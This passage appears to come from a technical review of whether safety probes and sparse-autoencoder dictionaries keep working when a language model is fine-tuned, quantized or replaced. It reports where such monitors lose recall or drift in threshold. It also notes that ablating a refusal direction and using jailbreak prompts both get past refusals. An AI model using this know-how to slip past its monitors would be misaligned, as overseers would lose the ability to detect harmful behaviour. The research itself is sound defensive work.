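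So the dictionaries disagree partly because the same space can be divided up in several ways. This limits any comparison between A and B, because a feature that seems to be missing from B may only be missing from B's dictionary. Dismissing the unstable entries may also be unwise in safety work. Deleting them does little harm on ordinary text, but misuse is rare in such text, so this result may not show whether the entries matter for detecting it.

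### Comparing dictionaries from different models

Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries across models in two stages. They first ran the same text through both models and paired each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases in which several entries had the same partner. Typically, about 20 per cent of the pairs remained.

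They then used two measures to test whether the dictionary directions of the surviving entries were arranged similarly in the two spaces. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each set and measures how well weighted sums in one set can match weighted sums in the other. It tolerates stretching as well as rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of entries in each model and checks whether the two models rank the pairs by distance in the same order.

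The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two Google models of different sizes, was 0.70. It was 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random, so the filtering alone can't explain the high score. The RSA score was only 0.195, though its random baseline was close to zero. A pure rotation would have preserved all the distances, so these scores suggest a looser resemblance. A translated probe could still work despite stretching, but the scores cover only the features that survived the filters, and a safety team can't tell from them whether its deception feature is included.

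Agreement also varied by subject and by layer. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, entries for people and roles scored 0.66, while those for countries scored 0.39 and failed the test against random pairing. Middle layers generally matched best. A comparison of Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B at a later layer scored 0.3, and only 7 per cent of the pairs survived.

### Reusing a base model's dictionary on its chat model

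A successor starts from the old model's weights, so it may keep the old coordinates, and a team could then apply the old dictionary unchanged. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on three pairs of base and chat models in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the base model's dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting the next token. A score of 100 per cent means no loss of performance, and 0 per cent means performance as bad as when all the activations are set to zero. For comparison, they also trained a dictionary on each chat model.

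| Chat model | Prediction loss recovered, base dictionary | Prediction loss recovered, chat dictionary | Variance explained, base dictionary | Variance explained, chat dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 98.85% | 99.01% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 97.64% | 95.75% | 59.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 25.32% | 99.40% | below 0 | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the base dictionary did almost as well as the chat model's own. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages make the dictionaries look better than they are, because the baseline, setting a whole layer to zero, is unrealistically bad. The gap is clearer in the share of variance explained. They also excluded activations of extreme size, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total and occurred mostly at the marker that opens a text. The dictionaries reconstructed these very badly. Further training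 of the Mistral dictionary on 5 million tokens from the chat model largely fixed this, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million.

The Gemma failure was severe. The model's prediction loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to unusually large differences between the weights of the base and chat models. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024) also found good transfer on Mistral-7B and much worse performance on Gemma-2b.

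Yet Lan and colleagues compared the same Gemma base and chat models, using a separate dictionary for each, and obtained an SVCCA score of 0.84 with about half the pairs remaining. They used a different layer, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they are compatible. SVCCA allows for a change of coordinates between the two models, which a copied dictionary doesn't account for, so a tool copied from one model to the other can fail even when their features are arranged similarly.

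A dictionary may reconstruct another model's activations well even if its entries change roles. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations only 7 to 9 per cent worse. But on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most (13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer), only 10 to 50 per cent of the entries active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes when they activate. Some of this change may be less meaningful, because their autoencoders keep only the 100 strongest entries and a small shift can move an entry into or out of that group.

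Their case study on refusal is closer to what a safety team would do. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 64 dictionary entries that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only 5 entries were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 entries into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. When they used the base model's entries instead, it fell only to about 70 per cent. A team that chose its entries on the base model would mostly have been monitoring the wrong ones for the chat model. However, the prompts had different formats in the two models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

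Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model through training with one fixed dictionary. The overlap between the dictionary entries active in the model and those active in the base model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, while the unexplained share of variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. A team that monitored only the reconstruction error would therefore have seen almost no change. The dictionary missed about half of the variance throughout, so it shows only part of what changed. In separate measurements at five depths, the largest change in any single feature was 0.013 in the earlier layers and 0.060 near the output, which suggests that tools reading late layers need more careful checking.

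### Readable neurons and tools that use numbers

Much of this work relies on dictionaries because researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023), for example, argued that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic. Two later studies challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

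These findings make neurons more attractive for studying a single model. Neurons are fixed parts of the model, so two teams that examine the same model will find the same ones, whereas two training runs of an autoencoder may give them different dictionaries. But an interpretable neuron in A need not have a counterpart in B. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to use the share of universal neurons, which they found to be 1 to 5 per cent, as a rough estimate of how many neurons have an independent meaning. If something like Cammarata's 90 per cent holds for GPT-2 as well, that estimate was far too low, and most interpretable neurons have no close match even in a model that differs only in its seed. Interpretable features can also lack a counterpart, since many of the unshared dictionary entries of Paulo and Belrose were easy to interpret.

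Unit-level similarity therefore matters for tools that refer to a neuron or dictionary entry by its number, such as a monitor that raises a flag when neuron 945 in layer 23 exceeds some value, a control that holds dictionary entry 12,000 at zero, or an audit report that attributes a behaviour to a list of entries. If the company trained B from scratch, the numbers don't identify matching units in B, and the team has to search for counterparts that may not exist. If B is a successor of A, the neurons keep their numbers but may activate in different situations. Retraining the autoencoder changes the dictionary entries even when the model stays the same, so the team also has to store the dictionary with the tool. A probe that reads a direction across the whole residual stream does not depend on individual units in this way.

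For the audit report to carry over to B, a well-correlated counterpart would also need to have the same effect on the model's answers. Suppose the auditors found a neuron in A that activates when users push back and causes A to drop its correct answer. A neuron in B might activate on exactly the same messages but have no influence on B's answer. To test this, the team would have to change that neuron's activation and see whether B's answer changes.

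## Copying a probe unchanged to an updated version of the same model

None of these comparisons of neurons and dictionaries applied a probe from one model to another. This is easiest to test on an updated version of the same model, because its residual stream usually has as many entries as the old model's, so engineers can copy the probe unchanged and see whether it still works. Two studies from 2026 did this. The copied probes worked almost as well as before in one study, but in the other, fine-tuning seriously weakened them in almost half of the cases.

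### Probes for harmful requests on chat and reasoning models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and copied each probe to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. DeepSeek calls this distillation, although the new model learns from text rather than from the teacher's probabilities or scores, which Nielsen and colleagues used in their bird experiment.

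The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. A probe that only detected such words would therefore do badly. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained the probe on seven, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every group. The probe used activations from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. All the models received the prompts as plain text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message in a chat model.

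| Base model | AUROC on base model | Copied to reasoning model | Retrained on reasoning model | Copied to chat model | Retrained on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

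Copying changed the AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. The gains are plausible because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models do, and a retrained probe always beat the original. Copied probes scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than retrained ones.

These results come from only 450 prompts, so they don't rule out a moderate loss. The 95 per cent intervals for the reasoning models reach down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that they are too narrow because any two of the eight tests share most of their training data. But a larger test gave similar results. It used 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a collection not used in training, and copying changed the AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.053.

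### What a rotation should cost

The successors' activations had nevertheless changed considerably. For each model, Tsatsos computed a safety direction, which points from the average activations on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. This direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. In the reasoning models, 38 directions based on unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts, so the change was not specific to safety.

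A simple model predicts how much a rotation should harm a copied probe. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of points in activation space, with the same spread in every direction. Let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by that spread. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other separates the classes' average scores by d′ spreads. If the update turns the line between the centres by an angle θ, the copied probe measures only the part of that distance along its own direction. The spread of the scores stays the same because the clouds are round, so the class separation falls from d′ to d′ cos θ.

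To convert this into an AUROC, pick one unsafe and one safe prompt at random. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the difference between the two scores does too. Its mean is d′ and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 30 degrees multiplies d′ by 0.87, giving 1.81, and lowers the AUROC only slightly, to about 0.90. A rotation of 60 degrees would halve d′ and lower the AUROC to 0.77.

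On the reasoning models, the copied probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a retrained probe achieves, more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe doesn't respond to, like the invisible directions of Lee and Kondor.

Real clouds aren't round, which can make such a rotation nearly harmless. Suppose the displacement between the two centres rotates by 30 degrees, from (2, 0) to (1.73, 1), and the copied probe uses only the first entry. If both entries have a spread of 1, a retrained probe can reach a separation of 2, and the copied probe's 1.73 is 87 per cent of that. But if prompts of the same class vary three times as much along the second entry, that entry is too noisy to help much, so a retrained probe reaches only 1.76 and the copied probe's 1.73 is 98 per cent of that.

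The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from four model families, and on the chat models the probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two. Across all eight successors, the angle showed no clear relation to the change in AUROC, so a safety team can't use the angle in place of testing the probe.

### Alarming words and thresholds

A probe could also carry over well because it responds to something superficial that every version of a model represents. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on only the text of the prompts. The best one, which used counts of short character sequences, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Some of the performance that carried over therefore probably came from detecting how dangerous a request sounds.

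Thresholds didn't carry over from XSTest to OR-Bench, even on the same model. For each base model, Tsatsos chose the threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. That threshold caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the probe gave them lower scores.

Changing the model also shifts the probes' scores. At the default threshold, a 50 per cent chance of harm, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign requests that sound harmful when run on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent when run on the reasoning models.

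In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect for 16 publicly released updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts on the old model, then applied both the probe and the threshold to the new one. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, which made 18 cases in total. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

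The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, when Shire and Kim moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. For the company with a million requests a day, almost all of them harmless, this would raise the number of false flags from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day. Recall also rose, from 40 to 79 per cent, but only because the monitor was flagging far more of everything. After they reset the threshold to 1 per cent false positives, recall was 35 per cent.

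The next version of the same chat model had the opposite effect. Recall fell from 74 to 37 per cent, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A team that checked only the AUROC would have seen nearly the same small change in both cases, and would not have noticed that one monitor was sending reviewers too many flags and the other was missing half of what it used to catch.

A uniform shift in scores explains much of the change in the false-positive rate, but not all of it. Shire and Kim shifted the old scores of benign prompts so that their mean matched the new model's. This reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 73 per cent of 63 tests, and in 90 per cent when they also adjusted the spread. So an update can change the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

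The content of the training also mattered. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves, once on general instructions and once on safety examples. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target for the general version and 21 times the target for the safety version. Training for 16 times as long didn't increase the error. Shire and Kim think safety training may push benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but they haven't shown that this is the cause.

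Resetting the threshold is an easy repair. Shire and Kim report doing this in nine cases, using 1,000 stored benign prompts, and the average false-positive rate returned to within 2 per cent of its target.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied two kinds of changes that companies routinely make to a model they already use. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. Engineers can keep these additions separate or merge them into the weights. They can also train them on top of a quantized model, which is called QLoRA.

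Duan trained four kinds of probe on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and copied them to versions of those models made by twelve kinds of update. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 combinations. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | Failure |
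|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Engineers design quantization to leave a model's outputs unchanged, and Duan suggests that this usually preserves the activations too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the additions made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the company runs the model.

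The number of combinations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The merged versions contain the same additions as the separate ones, and all the layers and probes for one update are tested on the same model. The fine-tuning results in the table come from only eight training runs, four on each model. However, Duan trained the safety version of LoRA with three random seeds and found similar damage each time.

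The four kinds of probe differed as much as the updates did.

| Probe | Median AUROC before update | Median change | Big drop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures include the quantized models, which hardly ever caused a big drop. For fine-tuned models alone, Duan's counts imply a big drop in more than 80 per cent of combinations for personal information, about half for harmful requests, and at most 12 per cent for requests to refuse.

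Part of this contrast comes from the AUROC scale. By the formula above, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35 per cent of its class separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19 per cent. The privacy probe was still more fragile when measured by class separation. Its median change corresponds to a loss of roughly 31 per cent, compared with roughly 8 per cent for the other probe.

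Duan offers two possible reasons. Personal information is a narrow property of the wording, and the model may encode it in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that the probe uses. But safety fine-tuning left the refusal probe fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always disrupt the probe for it.

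### Drift, prediction and repair

When a copied probe fails, the property may have disappeared from the new model's activations, or it may have moved to another direction. Duan retrained probes in 42 of the combinations to find out which. The median retrained probe recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The new models still represented the properties in a form a linear probe could use, but the directions had changed.

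Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model, and measurements of the probe's weights and the old activations. Duan compared it with a lookup table of average losses in similar cases. When Duan left a whole type of update out of the training data and tested the predictor on that type, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, against 0.58 for the table. The study included only two models, so to test the predictor on a new model, Duan trained it on one and tested it on the other. The correlations were then 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller improvement over the table than Duan had required in advance. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

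Translating the probe might correct this kind of drift, and it needs no new labels. Duan tried this on 216 combinations, using a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if the map recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. The actual results were much better than that, with the privacy probes returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the success depended on matching the right activations.

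Translation restores the ranking, but the threshold still needs checking. Shire and Kim tried translation in 27 cases with two kinds of map. With a map fitted by ordinary penalised regression, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it was off by that much in 13 cases. The probes' AUROC was fine before translation, so a team using them would have gained nothing from translation and would still have had to reset the threshold.

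### Why the two studies disagree

Tsatsos and Duan disagree less on the task they share than in their headline results. Duan's refusal probe was trained to separate the safe prompts in XSTest from the unsafe ones, as in Tsatsos, and it was the most stable of Duan's four probes. Much of the damage Duan found was to probes for other properties.

The task can't be the whole explanation, however. Duan's probe for harmful requests used prompts from WildGuardMix, and its performance dropped sharply in about half of the fine-tuned combinations. Shire and Kim used prompts from the same collection for most of their released updates, but AUROC hardly changed. Probes don't always carry over well on XSTest either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that ordinary probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC on XSTest after short fine-tuning runs on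 refusals, while probes based on anchor examples held up better.

The training methods also differed. DeepSeek's fine-tuning on 800,000 examples was a much heavier intervention than Duan's small LoRA additions, yet it did less harm. LoRA itself doesn't seem to be the cause of the larger drop in Duan's study. Shire and Kim trained nine versions with LoRA additions of the same rank, and the median AUROC fell by only about 0.009, against 0.037 in Duan's study. They say they can't explain the difference, because the model, data and task also differed. Tsatsos had hoped to include models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but the available ones had changed too little from their base models to be a useful test.

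Duan started from chat models and Tsatsos from base models, so copying a probe should have been easier in Duan's case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces a probe direction for whether a model is being tested through the training stages of OLMo, a family of open models. The base model's direction differed from those of later stages by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger. Among the later stages, the direction moved by less than 4 degrees. But a developer's own later training stages may change a model less than fine-tuning on a customer's data does.

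The choice of tokens is a more promising explanation. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the request itself. Duan formatted each request as a chat message and used only the final token, which is normally part of the chat markers, not the request. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared both kinds of position in six base models and their post-trained versions, using probes that detected whether a person or an AI had written a German text. At the tokens of the text, copied probes lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average. At the last token of the prompt, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A loss of 0.15 would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.93 to about 0.91, and a loss of 0.7 would lower it to about 0.84.

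This makes sense if post-training mainly changes how a model prepares its answer, since the model does much of that work at the last positions of the prompt. But many of Laubrock's probes at the text positions were already close to perfect, so they had little room to show damage, and none of them detected harmful requests. Duan's small check of 12 combinations is also evidence against this explanation. Probes on the model's response lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), so the loss isn't confined to the last token of the prompt.

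The choice of layer probably matters too. Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while Duan's totals cover six fixed layers, including some where a team would never place a probe. Shire and Kim found larger drops in AUROC away from the best layer, up to 0.106, though most models showed no large drop at any layer. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning held in both of Duan's models, one of which is from the Qwen2.5 family that Tsatsos also used.

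None of these studies changed one factor at a time. A direct test would compare probes that read the final chat token with probes that read an average over the request, using Duan's fine-tuned models and the same prompts and labels. Until someone runs that test, the token and format explanation is plausible but unproven for harmful requests, and it is unknown how much narrow training data contributes.

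### Which properties keep their direction

Base models and their chat versions share some properties more closely than others. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ in a given country or occupation. They tested whether a probe could predict a model's answers, regardless of whether those answers were true. They trained the probe to predict a base model's own numerical answer from its activations on a neutral sentence naming the country or occupation. Then they copied the probe to the chat model and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave when a jailbreak prompt bypassed its refusals.

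In many cases, the copied probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It did clearly worse in others, especially for political figures and invented names, though the chat model's own probe often did badly there too. The two models could disagree about the answer itself, which made the test harder. But Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which made it easier because correlation, like AUROC, is unaffected by a uniform shift or stretch in the predictions.

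Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar split between properties. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in base and post-trained models, while the direction associated with refusing was different. Post-training teaches a model to refuse, so it's not surprising that the refusal direction changed more. This is consistent with the stability of Duan's refusal probe, because Duan started from chat models that had already learned to refuse, and the probe classified requests rather than the model's decision to refuse them.

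Shared ancestry therefore often preserves the coordinates that a probe depends on. Tsatsos cites a similar pattern in deliberately backdoored models, where detection directions carried over only between models with the same base. But shared ancestry doesn't guarantee that a probe will carry over, as the privacy probes in Duan's study show. If the company's model B is a successor of A, its team can reasonably try the old harmful-request probe before training a new one. The team should first score the old labelled requests on B, using the same format and token positions as the deployed monitor, and then reset the threshold on benign traffic.

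## Moving a probe between separately trained models

Copying the probe doesn't work if the company trained B from scratch, even when B has the same dimensions as A. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026), Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries in the residual stream. The probes used the activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice trivia question, and predicted either the option it was about to choose or the correct one. Probes of this kind averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on their own models. Copied between these two models, they averaged 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Some ranked the examples mostly backwards, with an AUROC as low as 0.196. Copied safety probes averaged 0.497, which is also close to guessing.

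When Bakker and Louizos instead built the trivia probes on each question's distances to a shared set of examples, the average AUROC between the same two models was 0.94. The other main way to translate a probe is to fit an affine map.

### Fitting a map or using anchors

To fit an affine map, engineers run the same unlabelled texts through both models and look for a matrix P and a constant shift c that bring P h_B + c as close as possible to h_A, usually by minimising the average squared difference. The old probe then becomes an ordinary linear probe on B:

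score = w·(P h_B + c) + b = (Pᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

The translated probe takes no more compute to run than the old one, and the two models can have different widths. The theorems don't guarantee that a good map exists at a middle layer, so engineers have to test whether one does.

The second method doesn't fit anything to the pair of models. It describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Moschella and colleagues proposed such *relative representations* in 2023 for other kinds of network. The idea is that two models may place the same texts at quite different points in activation space, but in a similar arrangement relative to one another. The angle between two lists of activations u and v is

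angle(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, however wide the model is. The engineers train the probe on A's angles. To use it on B, they run the anchors through B once and store the results, which requires no labels. They can then compute the 300 angles for each new input and apply the probe's weights unchanged.

Suppose A's activations have two entries, and the two anchors are a request for malware at (1, 0) and a question about baking at (0, 1). A new request at (0.94, 0.34) is 20 degrees from the malware anchor and 70 degrees from the baking anchor. A probe that subtracts the first angle from the second gives a score of 50, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags the request.

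Now suppose B's activations have three entries. The malware anchor is at (0, 2, 0), the baking anchor at (0, 0, 2) and the new request at (0, 1.88, 0.68). A probe on A's raw activations can't be applied to B because it has too few weights. But the request's angles to the two anchors are still 20 and 70 degrees, so the anchored probe gives 50 again.

Rotating the whole space or scaling it uniformly leaves the angles unchanged, but other changes that an affine map could undo alter them. Suppose a third model, C, matches A except that its second entry is three times as large. The baking anchor is then at (0, 3) and the request at (0.94, 1.03), which is 47.5 degrees from the malware anchor and 42.5 degrees from the baking anchor. The score falls to −5, and the monitor misses the request. Adding the same constant to all of a model's activations also changes the angles. Using anchors therefore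 avoids fitting a map, but it requires the two models to be more alike than an affine map does.

The engineers still have to decide which layers to compare. Bakker and Louizos avoid the choice by joining the activations of all layers into one long list (131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B) and computing the angles between these lists. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations influence the result more. When they moved probes between models, using all layers worked about as well as selecting a single layer on validation data. The choice mattered more in their fine-tuning tests on XSTest. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012 AUROC, while single-layer anchored probes lost up to 0.13, more than ordinary copied probes did.

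### Anchored probes for unsafe answers

For safety monitoring, Bakker and Louizos used six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 3, a separate text classifier, labelled every answer as safe or unsafe. Bakker and Louizos trained the probes to predict these labels from the activations of the model that wrote the answer, and also used the 600 training prompts as anchors.

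The researchers then applied each probe unchanged to the other five models. They report the average result and a *calibrated* result, which uses one probe for each new model. They chose the probe with the highest average AUROC on the other old models. This requires labelled examples on several old models, but none on the new one.

| Dataset and measure | Probe trained on the same model | Moved probe, average | Moved probe, calibrated |
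|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, AUROC | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, AUROC | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| BeaverTails, recall at 10% false positives | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat, recall at 10% false positives | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

Bakker and Louizos report that calibrated transfer keeps 85 per cent of above-chance AUROC overall. On BeaverTails, the moved probe scores 0.364 above chance and a probe trained directly on the new model scores 0.449 above, so the moved probe keeps 81 per cent. On Toxic-chat it keeps 90 per cent. A company with labelled data for only one old model can't choose among candidates, so the average column is a better guide to what it can expect, and in that column the BeaverTails probe keeps only 69 per cent.

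The loss of recall is more serious. On BeaverTails, the calibrated probe misses about twice as many unsafe answers as one trained on the new model. At this false-positive rate, both probes would also raise far more false flags than most companies could review. The recall figures assume the threshold is set to flag 10 per cent of the new model's safe answers, so a threshold copied from the old model could do worse. The figures are also imprecise because each test set has just 200 answers, and on BeaverTails only 2 to 12 per cent of the six models' answers were unsafe.

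How well a probe carried over depended heavily on the direction of the move. On BeaverTails, the Llama-3.1-8B probe reached 0.829 on Mistral, but the Mistral probe reached only 0.429 on Llama. Across both datasets, Mistral's probes averaged 0.664 on other models, while every other model's probes averaged at least 0.821. Yet probes from other models averaged 0.844 on Mistral. A single measure of how similar two models are can't explain this, because it would be the same in both directions, so something about what the Mistral probe learned must also matter. Probes carried over only slightly better within model families, where they averaged 0.849, than between them, where they averaged 0.808.

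Transferred probes did worse when the data also changed. When the researchers moved probes trained on BeaverTails to another model and tested them on Toxic-chat, the calibrated AUROC was 0.651. Transferred probes trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails reached 0.796. Most of the loss in the first case came from the change of data, since an anchored probe that stayed on its own model reached only 0.702. Many monitors face a new model and new data at once, because users of a new model may ask for different things.

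### Families outside the original group

Bakker and Louizos fixed all their choices on the original models before testing three new ones: OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. Probes for the correct answer to trivia questions carried over well, with average AUROCs between 0.902 and 0.944. The safety probes gave mixed results.

They also tested a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem correctly, using activations averaged over the first 128 tokens of its solution. Between four models in the original group for this task, calibrated transfer reached an AUROC of 0.780, against 0.818 for probes trained on the same model. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, recall of correct solutions fell from 49.1 to 38.7 per cent. The moved probe did about as well as an ordinary, unanchored probe trained on the new model, which had an AUROC of 0.779 and a recall of 40.7 per cent.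 On GPT-OSS, however, the moved probe was barely better than guessing.

| Task | New model | Moved probe (AUROC) | Anchored probe trained on the new model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| BeaverTails | Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| BeaverTails | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 |
| Toxic-chat | OLMo-3-7B | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Toxic-chat | Gemma-3-12B | 0.726 | 0.869 |
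| Toxic-chat | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| Correct maths solution | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.524 | 0.787 |

The BeaverTails rows are the least reliable. The three new models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0 to 4.8 per cent of the prompts, so a test set contained roughly two to ten unsafe answers, and one of OLMo's had none. The maths result is more reliable because the test used 500 problems and the AUROC varied little between training runs.

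GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may have contributed to the failure on maths, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences in design and training. This design doesn't always prevent transfer, since the trivia probes worked well on GPT-OSS.

### Affine maps between model families

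Lee and Kondor used linear maps to move probes from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. They started with 11 probes, including ones for toxicity, sentiment and jailbreaks. Each map had to match only the directions these probes read, at most 11 coordinates instead of thousands. They fitted each map on unlabelled texts run through both models, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They used labels from the new model only to score the results.

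As a control, they repeated the procedure with an untrained model whose weights were random.

| Property | AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

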